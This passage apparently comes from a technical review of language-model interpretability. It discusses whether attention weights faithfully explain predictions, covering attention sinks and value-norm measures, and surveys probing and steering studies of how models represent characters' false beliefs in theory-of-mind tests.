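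Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the prediction, even when the model had put a heavy weight on a single word. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights that were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the model's attention favoured the word "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01, which means negative. A reader would infer different reasons for the same prediction from the two heat maps. The main exception was patients with diabetes, where a few words in the notes are almost enough to identify the condition and changing the weights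 did change the prediction.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights using parameters that are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and set the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also considered the search too easy, because the film reviews averaged 179 tokens, which left 179 weights to adjust while preserving only one number, the prediction. They added that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

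Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. These did almost as well on the two news tasks, so shuffling the weights reveals little there. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained models that differed only in their random starting point. The weights in these models varied a great deal for notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those notes less remarkable.

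Next they trained an adversary, a second model that had to match the first one's predictions on every text with a single set of parameters, while using very different attention weights. On full film reviews, the adversary scored about as well as the original (0.905 against 0.902, out of 1), although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.62 on a measure that cannot exceed 0.69. On the diabetes task, a similar difference in attention weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690.

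In their last test, a simple network looked at each word in isolation and combined the results using weights borrowed from another model.

| Task | Original model | Same design, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
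| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple network on every task, while the adversary's were much less useful on all but one. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that pick out informative words. But this doesn't show that the original model depended on those words, since the adversary classified full reviews just as well with other weights. The adversary may have managed this because a recurrent network, unlike the simple network, can carry information from an informative word into the hidden states of neighbouring words.

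Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that very different weights can yield the same predictions on some classification tasks, and that this should worry anyone who treats a heat map as the only correct explanation of a prediction. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model did. Heat maps can still be plausible explanations, but showing that a model represents Sally's belief requires a faithful one, because the question is about what the model did.

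### From recurrent networks to transformers

Both papers studied recurrent networks with one attention layer, and their numerical results don't apply to transformers. Those networks used a single list of weights to combine the hidden states before producing an answer. A transformer computes a separate list in every head of every layer, so other heads may make up for a change to one head's weights.

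Whether adversaries can be trained to produce different attention weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed. A question about what Sally thinks is closer to these tasks than to sorting reviews into two classes.

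Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were weak because hidden states mix information from many words, so that a weight on one word's position is partly a weight on others. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately, the average agreement between weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) criticised Kendall's τ as noisy, because it counts the ranking of many unimportant words, but also found that weights agreed better with gradients in a recurrent network modified to keep its hidden states distinct. Jain and Wallace's explanation also applies to transformers, which mix information between positions at every layer, so the problem should be worse in later layers.

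### More tokens than dimensions

There is also a mathematical reason why different weights can give the same output, and it applies directly to transformers. Suppose a head attends to four tokens, and each token's value vector has two entries.

| Token | Value | Weight, version A | Weight, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Anne" | (2, 1) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "Sally" | (4, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
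| "thinks" | (0, 2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The head output is (1.9, 1.0) in both versions. A heat map of version A would suggest that the head carries information about Anne, while in version B "Anne" gets as little weight as the start token. The outputs match because the value vector for "Anne" is exactly halfway between those for "Sally" and "thinks", so moving weight from "Anne" to the other two in equal amounts doesn't change the output.

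Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can produce the same output even when the values aren't specially chosen. The weights must satisfy one equation for each entry of the output, plus one that makes them add up to 1. The example has three equations for four weights, so the weights can vary. In general, alternative weights exist whenever there are at least two more tokens than entries in a value vector. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so there is normally some room to lower them, though very little if one token has nearly all the weight. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so 66 tokens are enough, and a false-belief story with its question can easily be longer than that.

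For a given text, the model computes one particular set of weights, so the proof doesn't make them arbitrary. It shows only that other sets would have led to the same output. The head's query and key matrices may be unable to produce those other sets, which is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head combines values, and that the size of the key vectors also affects whether the weights are unique.

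Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, the corrected weights are identical to the raw weights for texts of up to 64 tokens, but resemble them less as texts get longer. The correction removes the heavy attention to the separator that Clark and colleagues had noticed in BERT's middle layers. The corrected weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

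### Attention sinks and the size of values

The separator token in BERT and the first token in GPT-2 are attention sinks, which are tokens that attract heavy attention but carry little information for the model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks across text-generating models, including small ones, and traced them at least partly to softmax. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters that replaced softmax with an operation without this constraint.

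The first token is a convenient place for the spare weight because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that it also never receives information from other tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), the heads of a model trained with a special placeholder in every text consistently concentrated on that placeholder. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing the information at different positions too much.

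A head can give a sink most of its weight and still take little from it if the sink's value vector is short. Suppose the start token has a weight of 0.80 and a value of length 0.1, while "Sally" has a weight of 0.15 and a value of length 4. The start token then adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output, and "Sally" adds one of length 0.60. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring attention by this product of weight and length, using the value's length after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In BERT, heavier weights on the separator tended to go with shorter values, so the separator contributed little. Very common words also contributed less than rarer ones, mainly because their values were shorter, since the weights differed little.

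Length isn't enough either, because values can point in different directions and partly cancel. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) therefore measures how far each token's weighted value extends in the direction of the final output, as a fraction of the output's length. In the first worked example, where the output is (3.25, 0.32), the start token and "thinks" both have a weight of 0.11. By this measure, "Sally" contributes 96% of the output, the start token 3.6% and "thinks" 0.6%. "Thinks" contributes less than the start token, even though its value is longer, because that value points almost at right angles to the output.

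Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the values of supposedly important or unimportant tokens to zero and checked how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Accounting for length helped, and accounting for direction helped more. They excluded attention sinks from this comparison because deleting one does disproportionate damage.

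That damage suggests that sinks do more than absorb spare weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink's values tend to point slightly away from those of other tokens, and shrinking them to zero made the model's predictions worse. Cunningham and Cirone think the sink cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant words. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites work suggesting that sinks hold information about the input as a whole. A low weight on "Sally" may mean only that the sink received more. This possibility matters when damage to a model's query and key matrices shifts the sink and worsens the model's answers on theory-of-mind tests.

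### When weights predict what matters

Attention weights can be a good guide to which parts of a text a model uses, if one first learns how much weight to give each head. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that blocks a model's access to random parts of a text and records how the probability of its response changes. The method then learns one coefficient for each head, so that a weighted combination of the heads' attention predicts those changes. After training on 2,000 examples with 32 such tests each, it needed no further tests on new texts and did about as well as methods that test each new text many times.

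One of their examples is a question about the length of the shortest field goal in an American football report. One head attended to the distances of the three field goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the weights of all heads mixes useful weights with irrelevant ones, and for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the average was a poor guide. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also uses the weights of individual heads as features to predict which regions of an image matter for a model's output.

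This is more favorable to attention weights than the 2019 results, but the weights still predict only which parts of a text matter. In the story about Sally, the sentences about the basket and the box could both matter a great deal, whether the model tracks her belief or merely compares two locations.

Other recent studies also show that average attention can be misleading. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model was told not to use a particular word. The word's mention in the instruction received almost the same average attention just before the model produced the word (1.1%) as just before it avoided it (1.2%). Those figures average over heads, however, so a single head could still have differed between the two outcomes. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) found a similar mismatch between attention weight and effect in a design where attention chooses between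 earlier layers instead of words. One source received less than half as much weight as another, but removing it did five times as much damage.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small models. The attention these tokens received rose by 16% to 24% in the models the researchers checked, but predictions barely changed in two models, possibly got worse in a third, and showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in the fourth. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information at their positions, not because of how much attention they get.

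The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It raised the scores by the same amount in every head, so useful and harmful changes could have cancelled out. The researchers also confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five positions apart, but the null results concern much longer distances. Tang and colleagues, who intervened only on selected heads, did change a model's answers about emotions.

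### Reading a belief off a heat map

Suppose a model answers that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and a heat map shows that one head at the last token puts a weight of 0.6 on "basket". That weight may not explain the answer, even though the map looks like a picture of Sally's belief. The value vector at "basket" might be so short that it adds almost nothing to the head's output, or other weights might have given the same output. By that layer, the vector at "basket" may also hold information from elsewhere in the story, and the answer may come from other heads. These doubts about the weight's causal role would remain even if the weight passed the covariation test.

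Changing the weight is more informative. A researcher could move it from "basket" to "box", leave the values alone and see whether the answer changes to "box". Copying the head's whole attention pattern from a run on a closely matched story in which Sally watches the move would better meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because the model itself computes those weights. Experiments that redirect attention in false-belief stories follow the same logic. If the answer stays the same, the researcher should check whether the head's output changed before concluding that the weights don't matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines several of these checks in a study of numbers, multiplying each token's weight by the length of its value and by the effect of replacing the head's output.

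Even a switch in the model's answer from "basket" to "box" needs to be compared with its answers to other questions about the story. Moving the weight to "box" might produce the answer "box" to almost any question, including where Sally first put the marble.

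## How the word "thinks" changes answers about beliefs

The choice of verb can change a language model's answer about a character even when the story stays the same. In recent experiments, models were more likely to name the place where a character had left an object if the last sentence was about what the character "thinks". Some did this even when the character had watched someone move the object.

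### Factive and non-factive verbs

Linguists call "know" a factive verb because anyone who says that Sally knows the marble is in the basket also accepts that it is there. "Think" and "believe" are non-factive because saying that Sally thinks or believes the marble is there doesn't imply that it is.

In conversation, "thinks" often suggests that the speaker has doubts, because a speaker who was sure that Sally was right about the marble would normally say that she knows where it is. Emmanuel Chemla described this kind of inference in 2008 as an anti-presupposition. On this view, "John thinks A" weakly suggests that A is false. A speaker can easily cancel the suggestion, as in "John thinks the shop is open, and he's right".

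If writers use the verb this way, "thinks" will often appear with false or doubtful claims in training text. A model could learn that association without working out what any character has seen.

### Twelve stories in 192 versions

Sean Trott, Cameron Jones and others wrote a set of false-belief stories for a 2023 study of GPT-3. In one, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while David is out or while he watches. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model supplies the next word. The researchers also varied the order in which each story mentions the two places, so the model can't succeed by always picking the first or last one mentioned. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, for a total of 192 stories. GPT-3 leaned more towards the original place, here the garage, after "thinks"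 than after "goes to get".

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the same stories on 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places as the next word. In 14 models, these probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models favoured the correct place in 74.5% of the stories and the average model in 56.4%, while people got 82.7% right. Larger models tended to do better.

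The study estimates that "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the original place by about 2.8 for people and about 2.9 for the median model. What the character had seen affected people much more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for the human response to "thinks", but not for people's sensitivity to what a character has seen. The explanation for "thinks" is only a possibility, because an effect of the same size in people could have a different cause. The study also left out the strongest closed models, which might have come closer to the human results.

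The comparison between the verbs has a weakness too. People can normally get wine only from where it is, so "goes to get the wine from the" may itself push the answer towards the fridge, and this could explain some of the apparent effect of "thinks". Comparing "David thinks the wine is in the" with "David knows the wine is in the" in stories where he watches the move would test Chemla's idea more directly, but the 192 stories don't include "knows".

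### Right about false beliefs, wrong about true ones

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on the stories. The researchers looked most closely at the OLMo 2 family, whose training data is public, and confirmed that the data did not contain the stories. The table gives OLMo 2's accuracy at the end of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

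| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Watched the move, "goes to get" | Watched the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

After "thinks", the 13-billion model named the original place in 94% of the false-belief stories, where the character missed the move and this answer was right. It also named the original place in 81% of the true-belief stories, where the character watched the move and this answer was wrong, so the 94% score alone overstates how well the model tracked beliefs. The difference between the two kinds of story was only 13 points after "thinks", compared with 44 points after "goes to get", which means that "thinks" made this model less sensitive to what the character had seen. The same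 was true of the 32-billion model, but not of the 7-billion model, which almost never named the original place without "thinks".

Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions weakened this pattern somewhat, while further training for reasoning strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that associations with "thinks" and with typical false-belief stories can help or hinder the models' reasoning about beliefs. They don't conclude that the models are unable to reason about beliefs.

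### What a model learns first

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked OLMo 2 and an older model family, Pythia, through training. Pythia models of every size trained on about 300 billion tokens and stayed at chance on the false-belief task. OLMo 2 models trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions improved late in pre-training, but the 1-billion-parameter version gained little from the extra text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false beliefs.

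The 13-billion model learned to report where the object was at the start and end of a story before it became good at identifying false beliefs. It also learned to say who had moved the object. This order makes sense, since one has to follow events before working out who knows about them. But when Rivière and colleagues asked who had put the object in its original place, the model kept favouring the character who moved it later. In the wine story, it could give David's false belief correctly but wrongly say that Marta put the wine in the garage.

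Late in pre-training, this model suddenly got worse at true-belief stories with "thinks" and better at false-belief stories without it. Both changes moved its answers towards the original place, so the improvement need not mean the model got better at working out what characters know. Later training further improved its answers to false-belief stories without "thinks" but did not repair its answers to true-belief stories with it.

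Rivière and colleagues then changed the last sentence to ask about the character who moves the object, such as Marta. She always knows where the wine is, so the right answer is "fridge". After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion model favoured "garage" on average. It also leaned more towards "garage" when David had missed the move, although this doesn't affect what Marta knows. A model that can report who moved the wine and where it ended up has enough information to get Marta's belief right, but the verb and the overall shape of the story seem to have influenced the answer more.

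These studies all use the same twelve scenarios. Their agreement shows that the effect occurs in many models, but not that it would occur with very different stories.

### Beliefs about the real world

The KaBLE benchmark tests whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact in claims about the real world. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) presented its 13 tasks, and Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published a study based on the benchmark in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", but Suzgun and colleagues found that models answered "no" more often when X was false.

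In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with 10 open-weight models, 1,000 claims and 18 ways of expressing a belief. After "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 49 points after "I am certain" and 50 after "I vaguely remember". After "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

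The models often checked the claim instead of answering the question about the user. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". The models were therefore able to report what the user believes in most of the cases they had got wrong.

In the stories, the word "thinks" made some models attribute false beliefs to characters too often. In KaBLE, models attributed false beliefs to the user too rarely. A simple rule like "expect something false after a verb of thinking" can't explain both results, but in both cases something other than the person's belief influenced the answer.

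### Altered stories, older and newer models

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-3.5 failed standard tests after small changes. In one test, a container has a misleading label and the character hasn't seen inside. Ullman made the container transparent, so the character can see the contents and no longer has a false belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered this version step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This inference about what a person can see comes before any reasoning about the person's belief.

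Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a program in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* called ExploreToM, which searches for stories that are difficult for a given model. It records what each character knows, including characters who watch in secret or miss something because they are distracted. On the hardest sets, GPT-4o got 9% of the answers right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. Because the search selects for errors, these figures are a poor guide to how the models perform on ordinary stories. Sclar and colleagues also found that the models had trouble tracking the physical state of the world, which may have caused some of the errors about beliefs.

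Newer models do much better on standard tests, though not uniformly. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 points above people on false-belief tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points below them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can still fail when the format changes slightly.

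de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The models handled most of them well. But on the transparent containers, GPT-5 earned half marks and the others none, and no model scored at all on stories where an object lies on top of something instead of inside it. In one of these, Lin moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower on returning, but Claude's reasoning called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

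de Haan and colleagues think such stories are hard because they require picturing the scene. Claude's reasoning also fits a simpler explanation, that the familiar plot outweighed the detail that mattered. With only two stories for each alteration, the study can't decide between them. No comparable results seem to be available for the strongest models of late 2026, which may no longer make these mistakes.

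### Does attention carry the effect of the verb?

Attention must carry the effect of "thinks" to the end of the sentence, since nothing else in a transformer moves information between words. But the information can pass through the words in between, and the heads that move it may not be specific to beliefs. Heavy attention to "thinks", or from "thinks" to its subject, would therefore not by itself show that the model tracks what David knows. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for example, responds strongly to the verb but is usually wrong about characters who saw everything.

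None of the studies that used the 192 stories tested whether attention to "thinks" causes the effect, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues did intervene on the residual stream of the instruction-trained OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They took the vector at the last token of stories with "thinks" and subtracted the vector at the last token of matching stories without it. Adding this difference, their "think vector", to stories without "thinks" improved the answers about false beliefs and worsened those about true beliefs. Subtracting it from true-belief stories with "thinks" improved the answers. The vector therefore affects the answers in the way the verb does, but the experiment doesn't show which heads deliver the information or whether their attention weights matter.

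Nguyen and Salim intervened on attention to the claim rather than to the verb. In nine of their ten models, attention to a false claim was significantly higher when the model wrongly denied that the user believed it. They then lowered the attention scores from the answer to the claim in every head. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on beliefs in false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed no clear benefit. In at least one model, then, attention to a claim can affect the answer about whether someone believes it.

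Research on the internal mechanisms behind false-belief answers has mostly asked how models separate a character's belief from reality. For example, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found attention heads that track a mismatch between a representation and the world. To test the verb's effect, a researcher could use a story in which David watches the move but the model still answers "garage" after "thinks", and reduce the attention from later words to "thinks". If the answer changed to "fridge", attention to the verb would be part of the cause of the error. Repeating the test with a story in which David misses the move would show whether the model has any other basis for its correct answer, "garage". If that answer also changed to "fridge", the model was relying on the verb even when it got David's belief right.

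## Reading characters' beliefs from the outputs of attention heads

The output of an attention head can depend on what a character believes even if the head's attention weights do not. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes to detect beliefs in the output of every head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They then altered the outputs of selected heads to see whether the model's answers changed.

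### Oat milk or almond milk

The stories come from BigToM, a test that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues built with GPT-4 in 2023. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about the milk. They labelled the statement true or false from Noor's point of view, and separately from that of an all-knowing observer they call the oracle.

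| What Noor sees | Statement | True for Noor? | True for the observer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| The swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Nothing | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| Nothing | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

They ran the model on each combination and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained one logistic probe to predict Noor's label and another to predict the observer's. A logistic probe multiplies each number in the head's output by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

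Probes on many heads could predict the observer's label, and the best head reached an average accuracy of 97.8%. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's label no better than guessing, though a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. However, when Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data, the best head for Noor's label averaged 78.3%. The ten best heads for that label were all in layer 10.

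Noor's label is harder for a linear probe than the observer's, for a reason unrelated to minds. The observer's label depends only on which milk the statement names, because the coworker swaps the milk in both versions. Noor's depends on the combination of the statement and whether she saw the swap. If a head's output contained only separate signals for these two things, a probe that adds up evidence could get at most three of the four rows in the table right, or 75%, with a perfect score on one version of the story and chance on the other. The best head scored 81% when the protagonist saw the change and 76% when she missed it, which doesn't fit that pattern, so its output probably does combine the two pieces of information, if weakly. Zhu and colleagues also tried small neural networks as probes, which were more accurate but could combine the two signals themselves.

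The middle-layer heads narrowly pass the covariation test for Noor's belief. However, her belief changes only when the sentence about what she sees changes, so the probes can't show whether these heads record her belief or just whether the statement fits that sentence.

### Pushing the outputs in a chosen direction

To test for causal use, Zhu and colleagues steered the model while it answered questions. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and replaced each head's output with

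head output + α × σ × θ

where θ is a direction taken from the coefficients of the head's probe, σ is how much the head's outputs normally vary in that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. In the first worked example, the head output was (3.25, 0.32). If θ is (0, 1), σ is 0.5 and α is 4, the altered output is (3.25, 2.32). The head's attention weights stay as they were.

In the Forward Belief task, the model reads what a character saw and chooses between two descriptions of what the character believes. Without steering, Mistral answered 95% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 33% of the false-belief ones. It usually picked the answer that matched reality.

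Pushing in a random direction made no difference to false-belief accuracy. Pushing towards "true for the protagonist" didn't help either, and accuracy went from 33% to 30%. This makes it harder to claim that the model uses its representation of the protagonist's belief, because the direction comes from the probes that detect that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about the observer's view may have outweighed the protagonist's. Pushing away from "true for the observer" raised false-belief accuracy to 49%.

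The most effective direction came from a third kind of probe, which distinguished all four combinations of the two labels. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the heads' outputs towards "true for the protagonist and false for the observer", Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 33% to 66%, while its true-belief accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. In DeepSeek-7B, a model of similar size, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% and true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%.

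### A lean towards the original answer

A model that tracks what Noor believes should answer correctly on both versions of her story. Steering raised the share of pairs with two right answers from 31% to 58% in Mistral but only from 37% to 38% in DeepSeek, where steering in a random direction gave 40%. How the remaining pairs divide can also be calculated from the published scores.

| | Both right | Only true belief right | Only false belief right | Neither right |
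|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 31% | 64% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral, steered | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 37% | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 38% | 25% | 36% | 1% |

If a model gets exactly one version right, it has normally given the same answer to both, so what Noor saw didn't affect its answer. DeepSeek got exactly one version right in 46% of pairs before steering and in 61% afterwards. The largest increase was in pairs where only the false-belief answer was right, which means the model chose the original state, such as oat milk, both times. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek favour the original state in general.

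The direction makes this likely, because a statement that is true for the protagonist and false for the observer always describes how things were before the change. Steering towards that combination could favour outdated answers in every story, even when the character's belief is up to date. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a model in which steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behaviour whatever the input, and so multiplies the odds by a constant.

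Mistral's more impressive result fits this model surprisingly well. If every wrong answer counts as a choice of the other option, steering multiplied the odds of choosing the original state by about 3.9 when the character missed the change and by about 3.4 when the character saw it. These figures are approximate because some wrong answers were invalid responses. A nearly uniform push could help Mistral with both versions because Mistral was already sensitive to what characters saw but strongly favored the actual state. Removing that bias would let the sensitivity show in its answers.

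The result therefore partly passes the test for causal use. The head outputs affect the answers, and the direction of the push matters, but the experiment doesn't establish that the push changes the model's record of what Noor believes. An interchange intervention between the two versions of her story would test this more directly. Prakash and colleagues used that method to trace how information about a character's belief reaches the last token.

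The steering carried over to ToMi, a set of stories with a different format. When Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with Forward Belief, Mistral's accuracy on ToMi rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on false-belief questions and from 66.0% to 67.9% on all questions. The direction's effect therefore isn't limited to BigToM's wording, though a general bias towards the original location could produce the same pattern.

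### The attention weights remain untested

Neither the probing nor the steering experiments measured attention weights. A head's outputs for the two versions of Noor's story could differ because its attention weights differ or because the value vectors it combines differ.

Zhu and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly each word affects a head's output along the belief direction. The influential words described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. These parts of the story are relevant to the character's belief, but a gradient includes a word's effects through every route to the head's output, including earlier layers and the values, so a high gradient for "oat" doesn't necessarily mean that the head attends to "oat".

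A researcher could separate the two explanations by running the model on both versions, giving a head the attention pattern from one and the values from the other, and applying the probe to the head's output. The versions would need the same number of tokens, so "Noor sees" and "Noor does not see" would not work, but a pair like "Noor notices" and "Noor misses" might.

### Twelve models, four changes of wording

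*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the probing with twelve models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It probed the residual stream, which contains the output of the feed-forward networks as well as the attention heads, so the results can't show which heads carry the information.

The observer's label was again easy to predict, with accuracy approaching 100% in most models and reaching 95% in the smallest. Predicting the protagonist's label took a larger model. Accuracy was about 80% for Llama-2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B, which was trained on much less text. Training the Llama-2 models for chat raised the best accuracy by 20 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion.

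In the early layers, the probes' accuracy on the protagonist's label fell below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and note that Zhu and colleagues' code replaced below-chance values with 50%. One possible cause is that versions of the same story appeared in both the training and test data. Changing a single detail always reverses the protagonist's label, so a probe that had memorised one version would tend to mislabel a near-identical one in the test data.

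The researchers used two controls to check for spurious results. In the first, they shuffled the labels at random and trained new probes, which performed at chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nothing in a story can predict a random label. The new probes should be at chance on new examples even if the original probes had relied on some irrelevant feature of the wording. In the second, they compressed the vectors to as few as two numbers before training. The full vectors had up to 8,192 numbers, but a fairly small set preserved most of the accuracy. The probes therefore don't depend on thousands of coefficients, but a spurious cue could survive compression too.

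Small changes in wording affected accuracy on the protagonist's label much more than on the observer's. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy, and so did adding the words "In the end", which should have made the question clearer. Stating the protagonist's initial belief raised accuracy. An irrelevant second statement lowered accuracy in every model. In the printed example, this statement comes last, so the probe reads a vector from the end of a sentence about a water valve. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model no longer represents what Noor believes.

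Bortoletto and colleagues also compared Zhu and colleagues' steering method with one that needs no probes. It adds the average difference between residual-stream vectors for matched positive and negative answers, similar to Kouwenhoven and colleagues' "think vector". In the chat version of Llama-2 13B, this method raised the share of Forward Belief pairs with both answers right from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% for the probe-based method. This is far better than any result Zhu and colleagues achieved. Simply favouring the original state can't explain it, because that would not let the model get both versions right.

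Some of the other gains are less convincing. Bortoletto and colleagues tuned the strength and layer separately for each score, so a model's true-belief and false-belief results may come from different runs. For the base version of Llama-2 13B, they report 85% on true beliefs, 88% on false beliefs and 66% on answering both correctly. If the first two figures came from a single run, the model would have answered both correctly at least 73% of the time.

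Before steering, four of the twelve models scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, false beliefs and both together in all three BigToM tasks. A model that always chose the same letter would produce this pattern if the correct letter was the same in both versions of each story. The probe-based method changed many of these scores to exactly 54%, which looks more like a switch to the other letter than better reasoning about beliefs.

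### Videos and negotiations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied Zhu and colleagues' approach to models that process video and text together. In their videos, two triangles move between rooms on a grid. The yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room and either leaves the door open or closes it. The white triangle then moves to the purple room, and the model has to identify where the yellow triangle thinks the white one is.

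*Video-Only ToM* (2026) found that probes on many heads, from the middle layers to the last, distinguished correct examples from incorrect ones. But for false beliefs, the correct examples used a video limited to what one character, a yellow triangle, could see, while the incorrect ones used a video of everything. A probe could therefore tell them apart by detecting which video the model had received, even if the model did not represent any belief. The paper also found that the heads most sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks are concentrated in the middle layers.

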